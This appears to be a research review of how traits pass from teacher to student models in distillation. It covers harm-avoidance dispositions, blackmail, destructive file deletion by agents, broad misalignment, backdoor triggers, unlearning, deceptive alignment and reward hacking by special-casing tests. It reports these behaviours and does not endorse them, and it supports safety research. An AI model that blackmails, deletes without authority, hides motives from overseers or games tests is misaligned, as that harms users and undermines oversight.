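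The fairest baseline is the student of the original teacher, because distillation from that teacher already changed harm avoidance. With the Qwen teachers, harm avoidance rose in all three students. The harm-accepting teacher's Granite student avoided harm slightly more often than before distillation, but much less often than the original teacher's Granite student.

The harm-avoiding students also became more cautious when only property was at risk. In these scenarios, the Granite student put the goal first 94.7% of the time before distillation and 81.7% afterwards, so part of what it learned was a general reluctance to accept losses.

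The Mistral results are much weaker. Those teachers differed by 27 points, but their Granite students differed by only 0.3. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the cause, though the slightly smaller difference between the Mistral teachers can't explain the weaker results.

### What in a correct answer carries the disposition

About 2% of the tokens in the Qwen teachers' answers were divergence tokens, where the other teacher would have predicted a different token. Tang and Yen excluded these from the students' loss and, for comparison, excluded the same number of random tokens.

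| Gap between the two teachers' students | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Without random tokens | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Without divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

These few tokens carried a large share of the disposition, but not all of it. The most frequent were articles, punctuation and formatting, and none of the top forty for either teacher was related to harm or safety.

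The disposition may pass between model families partly because the teachers kept some of their training vocabulary when they answered science questions. "Spread" and "round" were often divergence tokens for the harm-accepting teacher, as were "hold", "outcome" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding one. All five words also appear in the endings that Tang and Yen used to train the respective teachers, such as holding a change or rounding a risk down. These words could affect a student from another family because English words have similar associations in different models, whereas the link between a digit and an animal is specific to one model. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

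Paraphrasing did not remove the effect. Three other models rewrote the answers, and in all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often. The rewriting was fairly light, though. In Qwen2.5's version, over 90% of the words at divergence positions remained, and nearly two thirds of the words were divergence tokens again.

Tang and Yen also found the effect with on-policy distillation, where the teachers only scored the students' own answers to the same questions. For Qwen2.5, harm avoidance was 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are a third to a half as large as those from training on the teachers' text, but Tang and Yen tried only one training configuration and did not tune it.

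### Removing the examples that show a trait

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes the hope that developers could choose distillation data that transfers a strong model's abilities, but not its bad propensities, to a student. The obvious way to do this is to remove every example that shows a bad propensity.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that such filtering often works poorly. The student was a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The researchers trained it on answers to 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model, and varied which model wrote the answers. They then tested the student for three traits: doubting that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when a user repeatedly rejects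 its answers.

How much the student blackmailed and showed date confusion depended on the teacher. Both behaviors persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the student trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Teachers from two other families, Kimi and GLM, also moved the student toward their own scores. Students matched their teachers only loosely, showing less date confusion but more blackmail. Distress depended little on the teacher and fell when the prompts changed, so it probably came from something in Gemini's usual training prompts.

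The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. For date confusion, they picked out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

Deleting answers leaves thousands of others by the same teacher, but no examples of how else to behave in the situations the deleted answers covered. Replacing the answers supplies those examples. Google DeepMind couldn't tell whether the remaining answers contained mild versions of the trait or gave the student a broader picture of the kind of assistant that would have written them. For blackmail, the researchers suspect the student had learned a general tendency to role-play.

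An open replication also found that replacing a teacher's answers reduced transfer more than deleting some of them. Training on answers by Gemma 4 raised the blackmail rate of a Nemotron model, which had already had chat training, from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26.2%, while replacing Gemma's answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%. Blackmail did not transfer from the same teacher to a pretrained Qwen model.

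The replication also tested political censorship. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of documented facts on topics that are sensitive in China. A pretrained Llama model denied about 1% before distillation and 35% afterwards, even though a filter had removed all the answers that touched on such topics, only four out of 20,000. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers brought the rate down to about 5%.

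### Agents that learn to delete

The tendencies described so far appeared in a model's writing, but Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied actions in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as writing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "clean", and trained a student on the rest. They then tested the student on ambiguous cases, such as an account with unusual login activity, where it could delete something or choose a milder action.

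One control teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the deleting teacher, but with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. A second control teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which was both teacher and student.

| Student | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, step by step | Step-by-step runs ending in destruction |
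|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

When students had to commit to a plan at once, even the control students became more destructive. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned teachers' style: they all wrote short plans with a single action, and students that copied them acted before looking. When students could investigate first and each action took effect, the control students stayed near the original rate of destructive first actions, and only the deleting teacher's student stayed far above it.

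The size of the effect is uncertain. Three training runs of the student in the last row gave single-plan rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. A Qwen student averaged 25.5% across three runs, up from 16.2% before distillation, but one run ended at 3.6%.

It isn't clear what in the cleaned plans transmitted the tendency. The remaining plans used milder actions than the reversible-action teacher's, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more cautious. A language model that checked the plans for any destructive intent removed only one of 1,200, and transfer did not fall. The set of prompts that survived the filter may have contained information that no single plan did, because the filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the controls'. But the tendency also passed to students in larger models, where the filter kept most of the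 data.

### Misaligned teachers and repair by aligned ones

Askin and colleagues compared how broader misalignment passes through the teacher's text, through its probabilities, and through on-policy distillation. Each teacher and its student started from the same aligned model. The researchers misaligned the teacher by training it on bad answers of one narrow type, such as medical advice. The teacher then wrote text for the student, and a language model filtered out the misaligned answers. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B students gave coherent but misaligned answers in tests. The original model did so 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time.

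| How the student learned | Varied requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's text and probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The varied requests, which asked for advice, tutoring, criticism or summaries on many subjects, transferred far more misalignment than mathematics did, although the mathematics set was over six times as large. But even when the teacher wrote no solutions to the mathematics problems and only scored reference solutions, the student's misalignment rate rose to 21.8%.

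Askin and colleagues found that on-policy distillation made a student just as misaligned when they discarded the 15% to 20% of its answers that failed a filter. They ran this test on Qwen3-14B to check whether distillation had only reinforced bad answers that the student occasionally wrote by itself.

They also tested whether the teacher that scores the text matters more than the model that wrote it. A teacher misaligned on medical tutoring produced a student with an average misalignment rate of 52.8% when it scored its own text, and 51.7% when it scored text by a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports teacher scored the medical model's text, the rate was 12.8%. The scoring teacher largely determines where the student's misalignment appears, though the type of data affects how much is passed on.

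When Askin and colleagues distilled aligned teachers into misaligned students, all three distillation methods brought the students close to their original level of alignment. Aligned teachers could do this even when scoring the same harmful answers that had misaligned the students. Misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment, perhaps because the students' earlier safety training made it easier to restore their alignment than to weaken it.

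Other repairs were less complete. Tang and Yen gave their students preference training, which teaches a model to favour the safer of two answers. In the harm-accepting teacher's students, harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 39.3% for Qwen2.5 and from 28.1% to 65.5% for Granite. The original teacher's students still scored higher after the same training, at 52.1% and 72.5%. Fine-tuning on safety answers cut harm avoidance to below 8% in every student.

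### Why a choice can transfer while refusals do not

Tang and Yen found no consistent difference between students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers on tests of compliance with harmful requests. The main reason is probably that the teachers themselves barely differed. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0%.

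Refusal behaviour can pass through harmless answers when the teachers differ in how often they refuse. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher's refusals by shifting its activations against a direction associated with refusing. They then trained a student from the same model on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B, the most altered teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. With Llama-2-7B, a teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with 5%, and the student's rate rose to 25% only when the teacher's reached 94%. The experiment had no control teacher altered by a random vector, so some of the loss of refusals may come from general disruption.

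Distillation can also weaken a student's refusals when the teacher's are intact. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) distilled safety-trained teachers into smaller safety-trained students on 15,000 harmless instructions. It compared plain text with the chat template, the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. For each student, the table gives compliance on the test where distillation with the chat template did the most damage.

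| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

The Gemma and Qwen students lost about as much when they trained on the reference answers without a teacher, so their decline came from fine-tuning rather than from the teacher. Only the Llama student did clearly worse with a teacher than without one.

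Plain-text training may have done less damage because it mainly changed behaviour in plain text, while all the tests used the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues found that training with the chat template also shifted the student's internal refusal direction more than plain-text training did. Using the template for both teacher and student seems to matter most, although they conclude that the student's template does. The Gemma student complied with 18.3% of requests when only the student's input had chat markers, 16.9% when only the teacher's did, and 51.4% when both did.

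Such side effects can hide a small inherited difference in refusals. In Tang and Yen's study, the Qwen2.5 student's compliance on HarmBench rose from 12.5% to between 20.5% and 22.0% with every Qwen teacher.

A choice between two acceptable-looking options is also easier to shift than a firm refusal. For example, if distillation lowers the logit for the cautious option by 0.5, a student that had chosen it 50% of the time would now choose it 38% of the time, but one that had refused a request 98% of the time would still refuse 96.7% of the time. The agents trained by Dang and colleagues fit this account, since they often deleted things in ambiguous cases but almost never when the instructions forbade it. However, this can't fully explain the refusal results, because the untrained Qwen2.5 student already complied with 34% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, which left plenty of room for a difference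 between the teachers to show.

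## Do behaviours that appear only under special conditions transfer?

Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher showed its disposition in many tasks that put people at risk, but other behaviours appear much more rarely. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain word. On other inputs, the model answers almost exactly as it would without the backdoor.

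If the transfer set contains no triggers, the student sees no examples of the conditional behaviour, and testing it with ordinary questions won't reveal whether it has the backdoor. In the earlier two-weight example, the trigger corresponds to the second input, which was zero at every transfer point, so the student never learned the teacher's weight for it. But a neural network uses the same internal features for many kinds of input, so training a backdoor into the teacher may also slightly change its outputs on inputs without the trigger. Transfer then depends on how large these changes are and whether the student can learn from them.

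*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that common kinds of backdoor don't reliably survive distillation. Later experiments show that whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on what the student learns from.

### Refusing when a trigger appears

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, a backdoor that made them refuse harmless requests containing a trigger. Each teacher had two students, one built on the same original model and one on a smaller model from the same family. The transfer set was either 3,000 lists of numbers or 3,000 general questions with the teacher's answers, and it contained no examples of the backdoor. Some students learned only from the teacher's text, and others learned from its probabilities. The table shows how often each student refused a triggered request.

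| Student | Before | Numbers, text only | Numbers, probabilities | Questions, text only | Questions, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The teachers refused 99% and 100% of the time. Sequence distillation passed on essentially none of this behaviour, but logit distillation on general questions passed on a large part of it. The students in the last column refused only 4% to 6% of the same requests without the trigger, so they hadn't simply learned to refuse more often.

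These results are for the most successful of four triggers, and its words were also common in the transfer set. With the other three, students that learned from probabilities on general questions refused between 6.5% and 46.0% of triggered requests, or 22% on average. No student that learned from text alone refused more than 5.5% with any trigger, and the original models refused up to 6.0%.

No student repeated the teacher's refusal sentence word for word. The students refused in their own words, with some answering that they didn't understand the question and others that the trigger was a typing error or an invalid term. Mansurov and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge whether an answer was a refusal, and it agreed with human judgements on 98% of 50 examples.

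These excuses suggest that the students may have learned to object to any out-of-place word rather than to the specific trigger. A trigger in the middle of a request makes it look garbled, so both kinds of student would get the same score. The original models answered the garbled requests, so distillation did cause the refusals. But the experiment did not include requests with a different stray word or logit-distilled students of a teacher without the backdoor, either of which would have helped to show how specific the inherited condition was.

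### What probabilities reveal and text doesn't

Small differences in probability are hard to learn from sampled text. If an ordinary model begins its answers to harmless questions with a refusal 0.01% of the time and a backdoored teacher does so 0.1% of the time, we would expect 0.3 refusals in 3,000 answers from the ordinary model and 3 in 3,000 from the teacher. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities has a target for refusal ten times higher than the ordinary model's probability at the start of every answer.

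The student can learn the condition as well as the behaviour only if its training targets show how the teacher's behaviour varies with the question. If questions that somewhat resemble one containing the trigger raise the teacher's probability of refusing from 0.1% to 0.5%, the student can learn this difference from the probabilities. In sampled text, almost every answer would still be ordinary, so the difference would be hard to learn.

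Even without the trigger, the real teachers were likely to continue the refusal sentence once it had begun. Given the preceding tokens of the sentence, the Qwen teacher assigned a typical next token a probability of about 76%. The original Qwen model assigned it less than 1%, even with the trigger. Apparently the teacher avoided refusing ordinary requests mainly by not starting the sentence.

Mansurov and colleagues found that students could learn a backdoor by matching the teacher's logits on requests without the trigger. The backdoor must therefore have changed the teacher's outputs on those requests, so the exception to the gradient theorem, a trait that changes no output on the transfer set, doesn't apply. They suggest that backdoors don't transfer through text because the teacher's outputs are unchanged when the trigger is absent, but the logit results show that this can't be strictly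 true.

Sequence distillation may also have transmitted a little more of the behaviour than the refusal rates suggest. After sequence distillation on general questions, the probability that the Gemma-4B student gave to a typical token of the teacher's refusal sentence rose from 4% to 25%, averaged over the four triggers, compared with 56% after logit distillation. Some of the rise may come from fine-tuning on this kind of text, which can't be ruled out without a student of a clean teacher for comparison. Still, the refusal rate can miss a large shift towards refusing, because it doesn't rise until refusal becomes the student's most likely answer.

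### Does knowledge of a test pass more easily?

Mansurov and colleagues contrast the backdoors with another hidden property, knowledge of a benchmark. They trained teachers on multiple-choice science questions, then distilled them on the same two kinds of data, neither of which included science questions from the benchmarks. Students improved even when they learned only from the text of number lists. The researchers conclude that broad properties transfer through sampled text, while conditional ones need access to probabilities.

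One student, Qwen3-0.6B, was also distilled from a control teacher that had no benchmark training. Before distillation, this student scored 26.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and 50.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level questions.

| Transfer set and signal | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, trained teacher | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, text only | 28.3% | 29.8% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
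| Numbers, probabilities | 28.3% | 29.3% | 52.0% | 55.5% |
| Questions, text only | 26.3% | 31.3% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Questions, probabilities | 25.8% | 29.8% | 49.0% | 56.7% |

The GPQA result for number lists is very weak. The trained teacher's student gained 3.5 points and the clean teacher's student gained 2.0, a difference of 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198. Random guessing would get about 50 questions right, give or take 6, and the trained teacher's student got 59. The trained teacher scored only 56.6% even though it had trained on the test questions, so it didn't have much to pass on.

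The ARC result is more reliable. With number lists, the trained teacher's student scored 8.9 points higher than the clean teacher's, a difference of about 100 questions. Each setting had only one training run, but the four clean-teacher students differed from one another by at most 4.5 points.

It isn't clear that the student acquired knowledge of science, though. The teacher had learned to answer with a single letter, and the test compares the probabilities a model gives each letter, so a small student could gain several points by getting better at this format. The gain was also limited to the Qwen family. Gemma-2B scored 77.8% before distillation and 78.0% after training on its teacher's number lists, although the teacher scored 88.6%. Mansurov and colleagues point out that high initial scores leave little room for improvement. This explanation fits Gemma-4B, which already scored higher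 than the teacher, better than it fits Gemma-2B.

Part of the contrast between benchmark knowledge and backdoors could also come from how they are measured. A slight change in a model's probabilities can change its answer to a multiple-choice question when two options are nearly tied, but it takes a larger change to make the model refuse when it would otherwise almost certainly answer.

### A backdoor that passes through numbers

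In the experiment mentioned earlier, Dubiński and colleagues transferred a backdoor from teacher to student through lists of numbers. The teachers answered in French 95.5% of the time when a prompt contained a female name. The number lists contained neither names nor French.

Three students learned from the teachers' probabilities on about 90,000 lists each. They answered in French on 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% of prompts with female names. They never did so on prompts with male names or no names, which rules out a general drift towards French. The students also answered in French on prompts with female names that the teachers had not trained on, at an average rate of 20.2%, compared with 23.5% for names used in the teachers' training.

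This does not necessarily contradict the finding that number lists transmit hardly any of a backdoor, because Mansurov and colleagues also saw some transfer through numbers when students learned from probabilities. For one trigger not shown in the first table, Gemma-4B refused 35.0% of requests with the trigger and 1.5% of the same requests without it.

Studies of students that learn from text alone differ mainly in the amount of data. Dubiński and colleagues trained one such student on 4.5 million lists. It first answered a prompt with a female name in French after about 3.4 million examples. The share of these prompts it answered in French reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% two checkpoints later, at the end of training. Mansurov and colleagues trained their students on 3,000 lists, repeated three times. At that scale, the French backdoor wouldn't have shown either.

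Transfer also depends on which of the student's weights are trained. The 23.5% average comes from low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) of the attention layers only. When Dubiński and colleagues applied LoRA of the same rank to all the layers, French answers never exceeded 1.0%, and giving the student a higher rank didn't help. Mansurov and colleagues trained every weight, and their negative result for text is weak evidence that conditional behaviour is especially hard to transmit. The dispute over LoRA showed that full fine-tuning on about 10,000 lists usually fails to transmit even an unconditional preference for an animal.

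### A condition on the behaviour or on its cause

A behaviour can be conditional even if its cause is always present. The teacher for the 4.5 million lists was an ordinary model with one fixed vector added to its activations at the end of every prompt. The vector produced French only after female names, but it was also active while the teacher wrote numbers, so it could affect those numbers.

In a similar experiment from the same work, a vector made the teacher cheat at chess. The vector was also present when the teacher continued lists of numbers, a task with no opportunity to cheat. The three students cheated or tried to in 40, 40 and 32 of their 64 games, while the control students did so no more often than the original model. With only 64 games per student, each rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points, but the gap between the students and the controls is far larger.

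This shows that a tendency can transfer through data that gives it no opportunity to appear. Because the vector stayed active throughout, the result doesn't show that a mechanism inactive on the transfer set would also transfer.

At least for skills, students can also inherit more than a fixed vector can express, so the account in which the student learns a single steering vector is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with their two skills, predicting a random network's outputs and counting letters. They trained a vector directly on each task and compared it with the students. On the random network, the vector explained 39% of the variation and the student 38%. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the vector dropped to 11% but the student only to 29%. The vector failed on every letter-counting question with an answer above 10, the highest count in training,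 while the best student got 11.1% right.

### Abilities that the teacher no longer shows

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) studies the reverse case, in which a teacher has an ability but has learned not to show it. Unlearning methods train a model to stop using an unwanted ability, but they usually suppress the ability without removing it, so a little fine-tuning brings it back.

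The researchers trained small models from scratch so that they controlled everything the models had learned. They then suppressed Korean in a model that had learned English and Korean, and multiplication and division in a model that had learned arithmetic. The best method trained the model to assign equal probability to every token when given the unwanted material. It lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. In the language model, it raised the loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 12.4, about what uniform guessing would give, and barely changed the loss on English.

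Each suppressed model was then used as the teacher for a student with the same architecture but random starting weights. The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the original mixture of training data, including the Korean text or the multiplication problems.

To look for hidden abilities, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the unwanted material for 500 steps, using ten learning rates and taking the best result at each step. The teachers recovered their suppressed abilities quickly. The students relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a control model that had never trained on the material. The test measures the speed of relearning because any model can learn multiplication with enough training. Even the control model reached about 50% on the arithmetic task.

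A second experiment isolated the effect of the starting weights. Two students were trained to match the same teacher, which had never learned the unwanted ability. One started from random weights and the other from a model that had the ability. Both ended up with nearly the same outputs as the teacher, but the second relearned the ability far faster than the first learned it. Distillation had changed the second student's outputs without removing the underlying ability. A student that starts from a pretrained model may therefore keep hidden abilities that its teacher lacks.

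In a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee connects the result to subliminal learning. A fresh student must build its abilities from the teacher's outputs alone, and hidden traits tend not to pass between models with different starting weights. In the backdoor results, however, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-2B still refused 19.0% and 56.5% of triggered requests after logit distillation, even though they didn't share their teachers' weights. Different starting weights therefore offer little protection against traits that show up in the teacher's output probabilities.

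The transfer sets also differed. The student in the unlearning experiment was trained on Korean text, where matching the teacher's nearly uniform probabilities made it predict Korean badly. With a backdoored teacher, the transfer set doesn't contain the trigger, so the student isn't trained on the teacher's response to it. The unlearning result covers an ability that the teacher suppresses even on inputs that call for it, which is different from a behaviour that the transfer set never calls for.

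Hidden abilities can also transfer when the teacher's suppression is poor. One unlearning method left the arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, and its student relearned both operations faster than students of the better-suppressed teachers. In an online post, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the researchers report suppressing a teacher's ability to tell simple children's stories involving trees, but its student relearned the ability easily.

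In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers explains how harmless text can carry such information. Suppose a teacher has learned that a company has data centres in two cities, and someone removes every sentence about the second from the transfer set but leaves a sentence about the first. Where that sentence names the city, the teacher assigns a high probability to both cities, so a student that matches those probabilities also learns about the second data centre. Removing the sentences works only if the secret is never a likely next word for the teacher anywhere in the remaining text. In early tests, such filtering failed for the stories, whose contexts were all alike, but worked better for Korean and English.

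Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that adds noise to the teacher's weights instead of starting afresh:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_teacher + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α controls how much of the teacher remains. With α = 0 the student starts as a copy of the teacher, and with α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. Destroying more of the teacher made the repaired student relearn the unwanted ability more slowly, but the repair took more training. In the small models, the strongest setting resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, and used 60% to 80% as much computation.

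The method was harder to apply to Gemma-2-2B, where the target was knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks. At α = 0.25, the student relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 55% to 49%. At α = 0.6, the score was 25%, no better than guessing. The researchers had repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as its original training used, and they expect a developer with more data and computation could do better. So far, the evidence that a fresh student does not inherit hidden abilities comes from models with 100 to 300 million parameters.

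## Would a student inherit a motive that never shows in the training queries?

Two models can give the same answer to every training query for different reasons. One may want to help, while the other wants to look helpful until it has more freedom. If a student learns only from those answers, it isn't obvious which motive it will end up with, if either.

Iterated distillation and amplification depends on the answer, since each fast model learns from a trusted slow system and then becomes part of the next slow system. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Ajeya Cotra's account of Paul Christiano's scheme, explicitly assumes that the distillation step preserves alignment. The student has to act as the slow system would have acted, without losing part of what the overseer cares about or acquiring aims of its own. Cotra is hopeful mainly because this step can use narrow training methods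 such as imitation, which don't reward a model for bringing about large changes in the world. But the step has to work many times. If each round had a 5% chance of losing alignment, it would survive ten rounds only about 60% of the time.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a reason to doubt the assumption. Training selects a model for its behaviour. Some trained models may work by searching for actions that serve an internal objective, and many objectives can produce the same behaviour on the training inputs. In the worst case, which they call deceptive alignment, the model understands that training will change it if it misbehaves, so it behaves well until it thinks that threat has passed.

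Cotra's assumption can fail because good intentions don't transfer, whereas Hubinger and colleagues describe how a student could end up with bad aims even if its teacher had none. A control teacher that lacks the motive helps tell these cases apart. If its student also has the motive, the motive came from something other than the teacher, such as the starting weights, the choice of queries or the training method.

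*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) makes this disagreement more precise with an economic model. In the model, an agent does what it was trained to do in the situations that training covered and follows its own bias everywhere else. Training also changes the bias, which is how it can improve behaviour in other situations. But if the bias can be any function of the situation, this benefit disappears, because the agent can fit the trained situations and leave the rest of its bias unchanged. Cotra's hope therefore depends on the student's good behaviour on different queries having a common source.

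### A motive that tilts most answers

Suppose a teacher has a motive to make users depend on it. The motive never produces a bad answer, but at one token in fifty, where two continuations are equally good, it raises the probability of one of them from 50% to 52%. (These figures are invented.) No reader would notice, but each such token provides on average 0.0008 nats of evidence that the text came from this teacher rather than an otherwise identical one without the motive. In 625 answers of a thousand tokens each, about 12,500 tokens are affected, and together they provide 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1.

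Data that looks clean can therefore contain plenty of information about a motive. But a student learns by gradient descent, not by comparing two hypotheses about its teacher, so it will acquire the motive only if adopting something like it fits the data more easily than learning thousands of small word preferences. Tang and Yen's students picked up a disposition from correct science answers, which suggests that this can happen.

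A student might also infer what kind of assistant would have written the answers and fill in the rest from what it read in pretraining. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues on these grounds that one generation of models will tend to resemble the last. It predicts that developers will be able to correct specific, noticeable behaviours fairly easily, but suggests that abstract goals could be hard to change.

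The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) trained a Qwen model on answers by Gemma, a Google model prone to expressions of despair, and the student's answers became gloomier. Removing every training answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but its answers stayed just as gloomy, so the gloom didn't depend on the teacher being named in the data. Google DeepMind adds that a single "Gemini-ness" is unlikely to explain its results, because the three traits it studied responded differently to changes in the data.

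### A motive that acts only in rare situations

A teacher might behave well unless it finds an unguarded opportunity to copy its own weights. If one query in 100,000 offers such an opportunity, a transfer set of 10,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none. Any example that did occur would probably be conspicuous enough for a filter to catch.

The student can then acquire the motive only if it affects the teacher's other answers, as happened in the backdoor and chess experiments.

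A motive to behave well only under observation might be active all the time, like the chess vector, because the teacher has to keep judging whether anyone is watching. Models seem to make related judgements without writing them down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic test that monitored the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. The monitor found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. Such activity might still not change the answers enough for a student to learn from it.

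Google DeepMind's blackmail results also suggest that rare behaviour can depend on training answers that seem to have little to do with it. The researchers replaced only 89 of the 10,000 Olmo answers with Gemini's, all for safety prompts that one of the two models had refused. The student then blackmailed more often in the test scenario.

### A motive that changes nothing on the transfer set

Suppose a teacher with the motive gives exactly the same probabilities on every query as a control teacher without it. A student that learns only from a teacher's outputs is determined by its starting weights, the queries, those outputs and the random choices made during training. If all of these are the same, the two teachers produce students with identical weights, however strong the motive is and however intelligent the student. This also holds for on-policy distillation, because identical students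 write identical text and both teachers give it the same scores.

The argument fails if the student also matches the teacher's internal features or starts from the teacher's weights, since the motive may be present in either. Redwood Research excludes these methods from its proposals because they would give up many of distillation's safety advantages.

By the same argument, a student can't inherit an overseer's good intentions if an ill-meaning overseer would give identical answers to all the queries. Iterated distillation therefore needs queries that the two overseers would answer differently. It also can't rely on the theorem about shared starting weights, because its teacher is a person working with several copies of a model, and no small change in the student's weights would turn the student into that combination.

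Two large networks are unlikely to be exactly equal, but the limiting case shows what a clean result would mean. A student that inherits no motive from its teacher can still develop one on its own. Redwood Research considers whether training any sufficiently capable model to perform well tends to produce a schemer, a model that secretly works against its developers. In that case, which Redwood calls "basically hopeless", changing the teacher or cleaning the data wouldn't help. The student may also have had the motive before distillation, just as one of Lee and colleagues' students kept an ability that its teacher never had.

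### Correct answers written with cheating in view

The most direct evidence about intentions comes from programming. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by special-casing the wrong one, meaning it handled that case as an exception, and this counted as cheating. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and the model cheated this way 28% of the time.

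They then drew ten attempts per problem and kept only the honest solutions, using a language model to reject attempts that cheated and then removing two or three more that it had missed. This left 146 solutions, each with the reasoning that preceded it. In the control condition, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the original system prompt. In the main condition, they removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompt before fine-tuning.

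On new problems of the same kind, the control model cheated less than before training, as expected after 146 honest examples. The model trained without the encouragement cheated significantly more than before. Azarbal and colleagues first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and nobody had to judge what counted as cheating.

The reasoning texts explain much of this. In the final data set, 50% of them mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. The system prompt accounts for this attention to the tests when it is present, but without it the model has to learn to think about the tests unprompted.

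Honest examples could then increase cheating, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a model considers special-casing on 10% of problems and goes through with it half the time, so it cheats on 5%. If training makes it consider special-casing on 40% of problems but go through with it only 30% of the time, it now cheats on 12%. A model that already considers special-casing on 90% of problems has little room to consider it more often. If that rate stays the same and the model goes through with it 40% of the time instead of 60%, its cheating drops from 54% to 36%.

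Results from other models fit this account. Training on the same 146 solutions made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. In every model, training without the encouragement led to more cheating than training with it. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't purely subliminal, though a subliminal component might explain why it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that had written the data.

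They also report that training on honest solutions without the encouragement produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating solutions. As a reader pointed out, this comparison is uneven, because the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for cheating, so that model could learn to cheat only when told to.

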